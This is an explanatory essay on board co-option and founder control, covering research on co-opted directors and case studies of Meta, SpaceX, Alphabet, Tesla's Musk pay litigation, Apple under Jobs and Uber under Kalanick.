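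The model also implies that comparisons between boards are hard to interpret. If successful chief executives obtain friendlier boards, companies with friendly boards may do well even if those boards are harmful. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a survey of earlier research, found no relation between a board's composition and company performance. It did find that composition correlated with boards' decisions about replacing chief executives, executive pay, acquisitions and takeover defences.

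### Measuring co-option

Coles and colleagues tried to measure a chief executive's influence by counting co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Their basic measure is

co-option = co-opted directors / all directors.

A second version gives more weight to directors who have served longer, on the assumption that their influence grows with time:

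weighted co-option = years served by co-opted directors / years served by all directors.

On a hypothetical board of nine, the chief executive took office five years ago. Four members, including the chief executive, were already directors and have served 12, 10, 9 and 9 years. The other five joined later and have served 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 years, so co-option is 5/9, or 0.56. These five account for 12 of the board's 52 total years of service, so weighted co-option is only 0.23. If everyone stays for another three years, co-option will not change, but weighted co-option will rise to 27/79, or 0.34.

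Suppose everyone on this board except the chief executive passes the independence tests. The board is 89 percent independent by the usual count, but only three of the nine members, or 33 percent, are independent directors who joined before the chief executive took over. Coles and colleagues call the 33 percent figure "non-co-opted independence".

They calculated these measures for S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, with about 18,000 observations, each covering one company in one year. Average co-option was 0.47, or 0.31 when weighted. They compared each company with itself at different times, allowing for its size, the chief executive's time in office and other features of the board. The table gives their estimates for a rise of one standard deviation in co-option, which is 0.32, or about three seats on a board of nine. The last column gives results from a separate test using a change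 in stock exchange rules.

| Outcome | When co-option rises by 0.32 | Test using the 2002 rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and the chief executive's early departure | Weaker by almost two-thirds | Weaker, but only marginally significant |
| Chief executive's pay | 7 percent higher, or about $345,000 a year | Higher |
| Link between the chief executive's wealth and the share price | 12 percent weaker, not statistically significant | No significant effect |
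| Spending on buildings, equipment and other physical assets | 3 percent higher | No significant effect |

The usual measure of board independence explained little of this. Co-opted directors who counted as independent were associated with weak supervision about as strongly as co-opted directors in general. Boards with more independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office showed the opposite pattern, with lower chief executive pay and a closer link between poor returns and the chief executive's departure. This is some of the best evidence that independence tests are incomplete because they ignore how a director came to the board.

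Successful chief executives may earn both friendlier boards and higher pay, so Coles and colleagues used a rule change to test whether co-option itself raises pay. In 2002 the NYSE and Nasdaq proposed requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to add some, and the new directors counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. Co-option therefore rose for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's success. Pay still rose with co-option in this test, but the estimate was almost four times as large as the original one. It implies that replacing a board with no co-opted directors with a fully co-opted one would more than double pay, which is hard to believe. Other reforms arrived at the same time, and Coles and colleagues could separate out their effects only by assuming that they affected companies that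 had to add directors and companies that didn't in the same way.

Coles and colleagues treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, so their count of dismissals must include some who left by choice. They found that departures followed share returns less closely on co-opted boards, not that departures were rarer. Their coefficients imply that, at any plausible level of returns, a company was more likely to lose its chief executive early when more of the board was co-opted. This may be partly because co-option builds up during a chief executive's time in office and drops when a successor arrives, so it tends to be high just before a departure.

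The share of co-opted directors is also harder to interpret when the chief executive is a founder. If a founder has been chief executive from the start, every other director joined later and counts as co-opted. A board of nine would therefore score at least 8/9 whether the founder picked the other eight directors or investors imposed them. The measure can separate founder-led companies from others, but it is almost no help in identifying which founders control their boards.

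### Are co-opted boards good for anything?

Later research has found both harms and benefits. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link co-opted boards to more takeover defences, higher executive pay and poorer financial performance. The harm was smaller at companies with better overall governance and more diverse boards and management. A buyer who acquires the company can replace its chief executive, so a board that blocks takeovers removes an outside check on the chief executive as well as weakening its own oversight.

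*The bright side of co-opted boards*, by contrast, links co-option to more innovation, mainly through co-opted directors who count as independent. At these companies, the chief executive's pay and job security also depended less on performance. Coles and colleagues treat this pattern as a failure of supervision, but a chief executive who expects to keep the job through a few bad years may be more willing to fund research that could fail. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes the same disagreement between researchers who think co-opted directors encourage innovation and those who think they leave shareholders less protected.

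Coles and colleagues also saw some signs of a benefit in preliminary results. Co-option was higher at companies with features such as heavy research spending, where a chief executive's specialised knowledge of the business may matter more. At those companies, market value relative to assets rose with co-option. The researchers did not report the details because they wanted a sounder basis for the analysis first. If the pattern is real, it applies to many technology companies, and co-option may harm them less than it harms the average company in the S&P 1500.

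### Giving other shareholders a say

Bebchuk and Hamdani's remedy is to give a controlled company a few "enhanced-independence" directors, whom shareholders other than the controller could choose or at least block. At a minimum, these shareholders could veto such a director's first appointment, reappointment or removal. In the stronger version that Bebchuk and Hamdani favour, the controller would have a say in the first appointment but not in reappointment or removal. These directors would take a leading role only when the controller's interests conflicted with those of the other shareholders. The controller would still choose most of the board and set the company's strategy.

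Several countries had tried something similar by 2017. Italian companies had to let minority shareholders elect at least one director. In Israel, public companies needed at least two outside directors. Shareholders other than the controller could veto candidates for these seats and could re-elect a sitting outside director over the controller's objection. Bebchuk and Hamdani had advised on the Israeli reforms. In the United States, from 1976 until the mid-1980s, the American Stock Exchange required newly listed dual-class companies to let holders of the shares with weaker voting rights elect a quarter of the board. The New York Times Company was among 26 companies that still had such an arrangement in 2012.

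A British rule from 2014 let shareholders other than the controller delay the appointment of an independent director but not prevent it. The rule required their approval in a separate vote. If they refused, the company could hold a second vote 90 to 120 days later, in which the controller's shares counted as usual.

Changing who elects directors would reduce their gratitude and fear but would not give them better information. Strampelli, in *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies*, therefore also proposes giving these directors full access to information about the controller's dealings with the company, and disclosing more of what they think of those dealings. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) have since built on the proposal in a broader framework for dealing with controlling shareholders. These changes would not let a board dismiss a founder who was running the company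 badly, because the new directors would be a minority and would have a special role only in conflicts of interest.

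## What has happened where the chief executive holds most of the votes?

The chief executives of Meta and SpaceX, two of the largest founder-led technology companies, each hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, since before the company listed as Facebook in 2012. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 on terms that protect him even more. Alphabet's two founders together hold most of the votes, but neither is chief executive.

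### Zuckerberg's hold on Meta

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held 99.8 percent of the Class B shares and 60.8 percent of all votes on April 1, 2026, but owned only about 13.5 percent of the company. He could sell almost a third of his shares, reducing his stake to about 9.1 percent, before losing his majority of the votes.

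Even if Zuckerberg lost his majority of the votes, directors he had elected could stay on Meta's board for a time. Shareholders currently elect all of Meta's directors every year. If the Class B shares ever carry less than half of the votes, the charter automatically creates a staggered board with three-year terms, and only the directors can fill vacancies.

Meta is a controlled company but has chosen to have a mostly independent board. Eleven of the twelve people nominated in 2026 count as independent, and the board can nominate only people whom an independent committee has recommended. The lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, can call board meetings and put items on the agenda. Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the directors can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he has the votes to replace them if they do.

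### The Instagram purchase

In April 2012, about a month before it went public, Facebook agreed to buy Instagram for $1 billion in cash and shares. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg negotiated the deal largely by himself over three days and told the board on a Sunday, the day before the announcement. A person familiar with the matter told the paper that Zuckerberg had informed the directors rather than consulted them.

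The directors still had to approve the purchase, and they did. They could have refused, or asked for more time or an independent valuation. But Zuckerberg controlled about 57 percent of the votes, partly through proxies from other shareholders.

Instagram became one of the most successful acquisitions in the industry, and a slower board might have lost the deal because Twitter had also been interested. But Facebook's directors had so little time that they would have struggled to recognize a bad deal.

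### The plan for non-voting shares

In December 2015, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, pledged to give 99 percent of their Facebook shares to philanthropic causes during their lives. Selling or giving away that much stock would eventually have ended his majority of the votes. In April 2016, Facebook proposed giving every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then have sold or given away two-thirds of his economic stake without losing any votes.

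The board appointed three directors, Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Erskine Bowles and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to negotiate with Zuckerberg on behalf of the other shareholders. The directors could have rejected the plan, demanded compensation for those shareholders or insisted on their separate approval. They obtained a term that would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in certain circumstances if he stopped leading the company, but they recommended the plan without requiring a separate vote.

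Shareholders sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, and their filings revealed that Andreessen, who was supposed to be bargaining against Zuckerberg, had coached him in private messages during the negotiations. He passed on the other committee members' concerns. During one call, he told Zuckerberg that an argument wasn't helping, then encouraged him when he changed course. In another message, he said the biggest issue was how to let Zuckerberg take time off for government service without making shareholders fear that he was losing commitment. Facebook defended the committee's work as thorough and fair.

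Zuckerberg's votes passed the plan at the June 2016 annual meeting, although most other shareholders' votes went against it. In September 2017, the board dropped the plan at his request, days before he was due to testify at the trial. He said Facebook's shares had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and keep control for at least 20 years without it. Given the timing, the lawsuit probably mattered too.

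Facebook had by then spent about $20 million on its defence, and it later paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A union benefit fund sued Zuckerberg and other directors to recover the money for the company. In 2021, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the fund had not first asked the board to sue. The fund had argued that asking would be futile, but it had not shown that at least half of the directors were unable to consider the request impartially. Under Delaware law, a controlling shareholder's power to remove directors is not enough to show that they cannot be impartial.

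### Who left the board and who joined

Most of Facebook's outside directors left between 2018 and 2020. Jan Koum, a co-founder of WhatsApp, left in 2018. Bowles and Reed Hastings, the head of Netflix, did not stand for re-election in 2019. Desmond-Hellmann, then the lead independent director, resigned that October, citing her job, her family and her health. Kenneth Chenault, the former head of American Express, and Jeffrey Zients, a former White House official, left in 2020 after about two years each.

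The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Desmond-Hellmann had privately given another reason for leaving: she thought the board was not working properly and that management was not taking its views into account. The paper also reported that Chenault left after disagreements with Zuckerberg over governance and the company's policies on political content.

Some of the new directors had closer ties to Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford, who joined in 2019, had just been finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Zuckerberg and his wife. She now chairs the committee that recommends directors. Drew Houston, the founder of Dropbox and a friend of Zuckerberg, joined in 2020 and sits on the same committee. But Kimmitt and Nancy Killefer, who also joined that year, were former senior Treasury officials with no comparable connection to him.

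In January 2025, Meta announced three more directors: Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship; John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor; and Charles Songhurst, a technology investor. The proxy statement lists their service as starting in 2024. Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Dina Powell McCormick, a banker and former government official, followed in April. Songhurst and Collison had both belonged to an advisory group at Meta. Powell McCormick left the board in December 2025 and became Meta's president and vice chairman the following year.

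Andreessen is the only outside director left on Meta's board from before 2019. The turnover fits the pattern of critics resigning and friendlier directors replacing them, though some of the directors who left would have done so anyway. The board counted Hock Tan as independent, although Meta paid Broadcom, the chipmaker he runs, about $2.3 billion in 2025. Tan retired from the board in May 2026.

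### The privacy trial

In 2012, Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, restricting how it handled users' data. In 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and executives, seeking more than $8 billion on the company's behalf. They alleged that the directors had knowingly failed to make Facebook comply with the order, and that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied wrongdoing. The trial began on July 16, 2025, and Zients testified that day that protecting Zuckerberg was not the company's reason for agreeing to the fine. The parties settled the next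 day, before Zuckerberg or Andreessen testified.

The settlement was for $190 million. NorthStar Asset Management (2026), an investor that wants Meta to adopt one vote per share, counts this among "repeated governance failures" and describes it in Meta's proxy statement as the second-largest settlement of its kind.

The directors could have commissioned independent checks on compliance with the 2012 order, demanded regular reports or replaced the executives responsible. The case ended too early for the court to rule on how much the directors knew or whether they had done enough.

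Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC required the board to create a committee of independent directors to oversee privacy. The audit and privacy committee now has that role, and only the independent nominating committee can recommend appointing or removing its members. The FTC thus limited Zuckerberg's influence in a way that other shareholders could not have forced on him.

### The child-safety settlement

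In August 2026, Meta settled claims by dozens of states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and teenagers. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and a separate one with Texas is worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) puts the guaranteed part of the main agreement at $12.19 billion over ten years, with the rest due only if other platforms accept similar terms.

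Meta also agreed to a default two-hour daily limit for teenagers, an overnight block and age checks, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). The main agreement still needed court approval when the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced it. Meta denied all wrongdoing (Scientific American, 2026). The settlement ended a trial at which lawyers had expected to call Zuckerberg.

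Some of the states' allegations concerned Zuckerberg personally. Massachusetts alleged that he had overruled senior colleagues who wanted to ban Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The board could have commissioned its own research on young users or insisted on limits like those Meta has now accepted. Kimmitt told shareholders in 2026 that the board had overseen management's work on young people's health and well-being, but he did not describe any decision that the directors had changed.

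The directors did publicly oppose one proposal, a shareholder's 2026 request for a report on including child safety in the way Meta sets executives' pay. Barchart (2026) reported that outside investors' proposals failed at the May meeting. The settlement came three months later, after Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who raised child safety at annual meetings, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recounts. Still, a pay rule would have had little direct effect on Zuckerberg, who takes a salary of $1 and no bonus or new shares.

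The guaranteed payments under the main agreement average about $1.2 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of Meta's 2025 operating income. Companies without a controlling founder have also faced large penalties, so the settlement alone does not show that a different board would have prevented the harm the states alleged.

### Meta's defence

Meta's board argues that the share structure lets the company focus on the long term, and that its independent directors look after the other shareholders. Facebook's early history offers some support. In 2006, Yahoo offered about $1 billion for the company. Peter Thiel, then a director, later recalled that he and another investor on the board were inclined to accept, but that Zuckerberg opened the meeting by calling it a formality because they obviously weren't going to sell. Twenty years later, Meta is worth more than a thousand times Yahoo's offer.

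Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality is harder to defend. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter asked Meta to cut its workforce and limit this spending to $5 billion a year. Meta cut thousands of jobs the next month but kept spending on the technology. In 2025, its virtual and augmented reality division still accounted for 18 percent of the company's costs, or about $21 billion. Ordinary shareholders might well have stopped the project, which has yet to pay off. Many of them would like the power to do so. NorthStar estimates that 88 percent of outside shareholders' votes in 2025 supported a proposal for equal voting rights, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated it.

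### SpaceX's charter

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, acquired the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. SpaceX's board now oversees a large AI developer as well as a rocket business. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 in the largest US initial public offering, which valued it at $1.77 trillion, according to The Daily Record's *Musk's SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026). In its first quarter as a public company, its AI division brought in $2.6 billion of its $7.8 billion revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

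Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. The company is incorporated in Texas and has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Musk holds more than nine-tenths of the Class B shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the share sale, describes two further protections. First, the Class B holders alone elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, and can remove those directors at any time. RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* described a nine-member board in April, which would give them five seats. All shareholders vote together on the other seats, but Musk has enough votes to fill those too. Second, nobody can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive without the approval of a majority of the Class B votes, so in practice he would have to approve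 his own dismissal.

Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who has studied controlling shareholders, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that the second provision "is not common". Controlling shareholders usually rely on their power to replace the board instead. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg, the decision would stand until he replaced them, in full view of investors, staff and regulators. Musk would not have to do this, because SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss him without his consent.

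While Musk holds most of the votes, the difference may be largely one of publicity and delay, but it would matter much more if he sold shares. In May 2026, other people held about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk would need only slightly more than that to retain a majority of the class, or about 2.9 percent of the whole company after the share sale. The other shareholders could then elect four of the nine directors, but he would still choose the other five and could block his own removal. If the other Class B holders sold and their shares converted, he could keep control with even fewer shares.

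SpaceX can also issue non-voting shares, but it can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The charter sets no date for these rights to end, and the bylaws restrict shareholders' lawsuits.

Unlike Meta, SpaceX intends to use some of the exemptions for controlled companies and does not expect to have a fully independent committee for pay and nominations. It also warns that some directors may have conflicts of interest because of their roles at Musk's other companies or at large shareholders. One director, Antonio Gracias, runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the money from the share sale was already committed, some of it to repaying debts held by Valor, X and investors in xAI.

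### How many votes does Musk have?

Published figures for Musk's voting power range from about 82 to 88 percent, mainly because they count different shares.

| Figure | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 85.1% | SpaceX, June 3 | Before the share sale, including 350 million Class B shares that Musk could acquire by exercising options |
| 84.4% | SpaceX, June 3 | After the share sale, including the same options |
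| 82.4% | SpaceX, June 3 (cover) | After the share sale, without the options |
| 88.4% | Council of Institutional Investors, June 9 | Not explained |

The figure on the cover also uses an older share count, from March 31 rather than May 1. It falls to 82.3 percent if the banks selling the shares use their right to buy more, and SpaceX (2026) reports that they did. The best estimate of the share of votes Musk could cast just after the listing is therefore 82.3 percent, which newspapers usually round to 82. In August, The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) again put his voting power above 85 percent by including his options.

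The figure of 88.4 percent for Musk's control of SpaceX after its public offering is probably a mistake. It comes from *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter in which the Council of Institutional Investors, an investors' association, urged SpaceX to change its terms. According to the letter, his control would rise from 85.1 to 88.4 percent. But the filing it cites shows a fall to 84.4 percent, because selling one-vote shares to other people reduces his percentage.

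### The case for Musk's control

In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, quoted by Webull, Musk said he needed control to focus on the next five to ten years. He argued that pressure for good quarterly results discourages public companies from investing in projects that take that long. SpaceX can cite its reusable rockets and Starlink satellite network, which the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* presents as part of what investors get in return for having little say.

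Those successes are good evidence of Musk's judgement, but SpaceX achieved them as a private company, with investors who had chosen to back a risky long-term plan. The successes do not show that public shareholders would have stopped him. His spending on AI may be a better test. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX sharply increased this spending in its first quarter as a public company and lost $541 million overall. The shares fell by as much as 11 percent after the results. Investors who think he is spending too much can sell their shares but cannot vote him out.

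Musk's large economic stake gives him a strong reason to want SpaceX to succeed, but it doesn't protect the company if his judgement gets worse. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* quotes governance experts at Harvard Law School who ask whether he will still be the best person for the job in 30 years, when he will be 84. Under the charter, he could be the only person with the power to decide whether he stays.

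### Alphabet's founders and their chief executive

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. In December 2019, Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive and Brin as its president, but both remained directors. Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, became chief executive of Alphabet too.

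Pichai has very few votes, so he could not replace directors who dismissed him. Page and Brin could, but only together, because neither has a majority alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the election. This arrangement leaves the founders in control of the board but makes it much easier for the board to supervise the chief executive.

In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026) give a common defence of founder control. They argue that a controlling shareholder can restrain a hired manager who has little money at stake, while thousands of small investors are too scattered to do so. This fits Alphabet fairly well, since its chief executive is a hired manager and its founders hold most of the votes. At Meta and SpaceX, however, the controlling shareholder is the manager, so nobody else has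 the votes to restrain him.

Alphabet's founders can still put their own interests first, as the 2012 plan for non-voting shares showed. Brin has returned to work on the company's AI models, which makes him better informed but less detached from the managers he helps to supervise.

Sonnenfeld and Tian credit the founders' votes with protecting investments that took a decade or more to pay off. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, is a plausible example. In November 2022, the investment fund TCI urged Alphabet to reduce its losses on Waymo and to cut staff numbers and pay across the company. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts two months later but continued to fund Waymo, which has since become a leading operator of driverless taxis. Without the founders' votes, TCI would have had a better chance of forcing Alphabet to scale Waymo back. Alphabet could resist that pressure without giving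 its chief executive control of the board.

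## Are most of the votes necessary, or enough, to control a board?

Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes at SpaceX. At Tesla, where every share carries one vote, he held only 21.9 percent when the board approved his pay plan in January 2018. A Delaware judge still found that he controlled the company in that decision. Travis Kalanick at Uber and Adam Neumann at WeWork had stronger formal rights than Musk had at Tesla, but both lost their jobs.

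### Musk's pay at Tesla

Musk joined Tesla as an investor in 2004, became chief executive in 2008 and now counts as one of its founders. The 2018 plan offered him options to buy Tesla shares in 12 instalments, each equal to 1 percent of the company. He would earn an instalment each time Tesla's market value rose by $50 billion and the company met a revenue or profit target. The plan could pay up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median plan at comparable companies.

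A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In *Richard J. Tornetta v. Elon Musk et al*, the court's senior judge, McCormick (2024), found the plan unfair to Tesla and cancelled it. To reach that ruling, she had to decide whether someone with about a fifth of the votes could control a company.

A block of that size goes further than it sounds, because many shareholders don't vote. Suppose one person holds a fraction b of all the votes, and shareholders together cast a fraction t. To win a majority, that person needs the support of

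(t/2 − b) / (t − b)

of the other votes cast. With an 80 percent turnout, Musk needed 18.1/58.1, or 31 percent. His opponents needed 69 percent. (McCormick gives about 71 percent, which is slightly too high.)

Changing Tesla's bylaws on directors and shareholder meetings was harder still, because it took two-thirds of all outstanding shares. With the same turnout and Musk opposed, the other voters together held only 58.1 percent, too few to change these rules even if they all agreed. Proposals to relax the requirement failed in 2014 and 2016.

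McCormick treated the shares as significant but gave more weight to Musk's position inside the company, where he was chief executive, chairman and founder. He approved every financial plan and decided which senior staff to hire and dismiss. After he bought Twitter in 2022, he asked about 50 Tesla engineers to help him assess Twitter's engineering team, and no director challenged him.

She also examined the six directors responsible for the pay decision. Musk and his brother Kimbal had recused themselves from the votes, and a ninth director was on leave.

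| Director | Links to Musk | McCormick's view |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Gracias | Over $1 billion in Musk's companies; close friend; regular family holidays together | Not independent |
| James Murdoch | Friend before joining the board; family holidays together | Not independent |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | At least $75 million in Musk's other companies; close friend of Kimbal | Acted as if beholden to Musk |
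| Robyn Denholm | Most of her wealth came from Tesla directors' pay; no personal relationship | Acted as if beholden to Musk |
| Brad Buss | About 44 percent of his net worth came from Musk's companies; no personal relationship | Acted as if beholden to Musk |
| Linda Johnson Rice | None | No compromising ties |

Ehrenpreis chaired both the pay committee and the nominating committee, and Gracias sat on both. Musk, Kimbal and Gracias recruited Murdoch to the board during a family trip, which shows how little a nominating committee may add when its members are close to the chief executive. Denholm, whom Buss recruited, had no friendship with Musk to protect, but she later made $280 million by selling some of the options she had received as a director, and she called the money life-changing.

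Musk proposed the size and structure of his pay plan in a phone call with Ehrenpreis in April 2017. Nobody on the board seriously considered an alternative until Musk changed the offer in November. He meant to ask for less, but learned that the new version would pay him more, and lowered it again in December. At trial he described this as negotiating against himself. He also changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the plan. Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the committee, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

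Ehrenpreis testified that he and Musk "were not on different sides of things." The committee did not compare the plan with pay elsewhere, ask Musk to commit any amount of time to Tesla, or ask whether Tesla needed the plan to keep him. Musk had made clear that he did not intend to leave, and his existing shares gained more than $10 billion for every $50 billion that Tesla added in value.

The directors had a reasonable defence. Musk would get nothing unless Tesla grew enormously, and most shareholders other than Musk and his brother voted for the plan. *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025) records that Tesla met every target by early 2023. McCormick answered that the company had misinformed those shareholders by describing key directors as independent, and that nobody had shown that the plan caused the growth.

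She borrowed the idea of the "superstar CEO" from the legal scholars Assaf Hamdani and Kobi Kastiel to explain why even directors without close ties gave way. Directors who believe, rightly or wrongly, that nobody else could run the company as well are afraid to alienate its chief executive and start to doubt their own judgement. This resembles the bargaining power in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, but a founder with this reputation may not need to bargain.

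McCormick held only that Musk controlled Tesla for the purpose of this pay plan, a narrower finding than many accounts suggest. She left open whether he controlled the company in general. An earlier case suggests that his influence varied. In 2022 another judge of the same court reviewed Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, a solar energy company in which Musk was the largest shareholder. He found that the directors had rejected several of Musk's demands and that Denholm had been an effective buffer between Musk and the rest of the board.

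### What the Delaware Supreme Court decided

On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 plan. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the judges could have done so by rejecting McCormick's finding that Musk was a controller, accepting a later shareholder vote as approval of the plan, or ruling that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy. They disagreed about whether anyone had broken the law, so they chose the last and narrowest option.

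According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), the court found that leaving Musk without the options was inequitable. He had already done six years of work, so cancellation could not return both sides to where they had started, and the rise in the value of shares he already owned did not count as payment for that work. The court awarded Tornetta's side $1 in nominal damages and reduced his lawyers' $345 million fee. Bell, Kristy and Grasso say in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission of Elon Musk’s 2018* that the new fee was four times the value of the lawyers' time, plus expenses.

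The two sides' lawyers disagree about which findings survived the Delaware Supreme Court's ruling. Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Law Firms Representing Tesla Shareholder Issue Statement in Response to Ruling* (2025) says that the court affirmed the directors' breach of duty. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* says that the court did not address liability at all, including whether Musk was a controlling shareholder. Wilson Sonsini's reading is more accurate. Nominal damages make sense only if the finding of a breach remains in place, but the judges disagreed about that finding and did not endorse it. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) likewise reports that the court avoided deciding whether the plan was fair.

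McCormick's account of how the board behaved still stands, but her legal conclusion matters much less since Delaware's legislature changed the definition of a controlling shareholder in March 2025. Someone who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now needs at least a third of the votes as well as managerial power, so Musk's 21.9 percent would not have been enough.

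### Texas and the 2025 award

Musk responded to the 2024 ruling by campaigning to move Tesla out of Delaware. In June 2024, shareholders approved the move to Texas and, for a second time, his 2018 pay. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Awarding Attorney's Fees and Denying Motion to Revise the Post-Trial Opinion* (2024), McCormick held that the second pay vote did not justify changing her decision. Other investors had hurried to sue in Delaware before the move. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026) reports that Musk defeated those suits in April 2026, including one that accused him of insider trading in the sale of more than $7 billion of Tesla shares.

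Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued. A case like his would be hard to bring in Texas, where a 2025 law lets companies set a minimum holding for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf. Tesla's board promptly set its minimum at 3 percent, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars.

By January 2024, Musk had sold many of his Tesla shares, partly to buy Twitter, and had about 13 percent of the votes. He wrote that month that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25 percent, which he thought would give him influence but still let others overrule him. In October 2025, he told investors that he did not want to build a "robot army" and then be ousted because proxy advisers had recommended voting against him. If turnout were 80 percent, he would need 40 percent of the other votes cast to win a majority with a 13 percent stake, but only 27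 percent with a 25 percent stake.

The 2025 award could give him those votes. It offers him shares worth about 12 percent of the company, in 12 instalments over ten years, if Tesla's market value reaches $8.5 trillion and the company meets operating targets. Before the vote, Denholm, by then the chair, warned shareholders that Musk might give up his job if they rejected the award. More than 75 percent of the votes cast in November 2025 supported it. Musk could vote his own shares this time, but the award would have passed without them.

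Denholm's warning may have been sincere and correct, but a chair who tells shareholders that losing the chief executive would badly hurt the company will find it hard to threaten him with dismissal afterwards. Musk's power at Tesla depends more on investors' belief that the company needs him than on his shares, so it could disappear quickly if they changed their minds. More votes would protect him if that happened.

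### How Steve Jobs replaced Apple's board

Steve Jobs had almost no votes when he replaced most of Apple's directors in 1997. He had returned as an adviser after Apple bought his computer company, NeXT. By that summer he had sold all but one of the 1.5 million Apple shares he received in the deal. In July the board dismissed the chief executive, Gilbert Amelio, and asked Jobs for help.

Walter Isaacson's 2011 biography of Jobs describes what followed. Jobs wanted to lower the price at which employees could use their share options, to give them a reason to stay. When the directors asked for time to study the idea, he threatened not to come back, and they gave in. He then told Edgar Woolard, who was leading the board, that Woolard could stay but the other directors had to resign, or Jobs would.

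In August, Apple announced that most of the board was leaving. Woolard and one other director remained. Jobs joined the board with three new directors, including his close friend Larry Ellison, who ran the software company Oracle. In September Jobs became interim chief executive.

Apple's directors could lawfully have refused Steve Jobs's demand in 1997. But the company lost about $1 billion that year, they had just dismissed one chief executive, and they had nobody else with Jobs's standing among staff and customers. In 1985, Jobs was Apple's chairman and owned about 11 percent of its shares, but the board still sided against him because it had an alternative in John Sculley, then the chief executive. A threat to leave works when directors think the departure would be worse than meeting the demand. That happened at Apple in 1997 and at OpenAI in 2023, where employees made the threat and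 Sam Altman returned.

### Travis Kalanick's three seats at Uber

Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, had a contractual power that neither Musk at Tesla nor Jobs at Apple had. In 2016 Uber's investors agreed to add three seats to the eight-seat board and let him alone choose who filled them, but he left all three empty.

Uber went through a series of scandals the following year. A former engineer described sexual harassment at the company, Waymo sued over stolen trade secrets, and The New York Times revealed Greyball, a program Uber had used to evade law enforcement. In June 2017, Kalanick took leave after his mother died in a boating accident. Soon afterward, five large investors sent him a letter demanding that he resign, and he gave up the job within a day.

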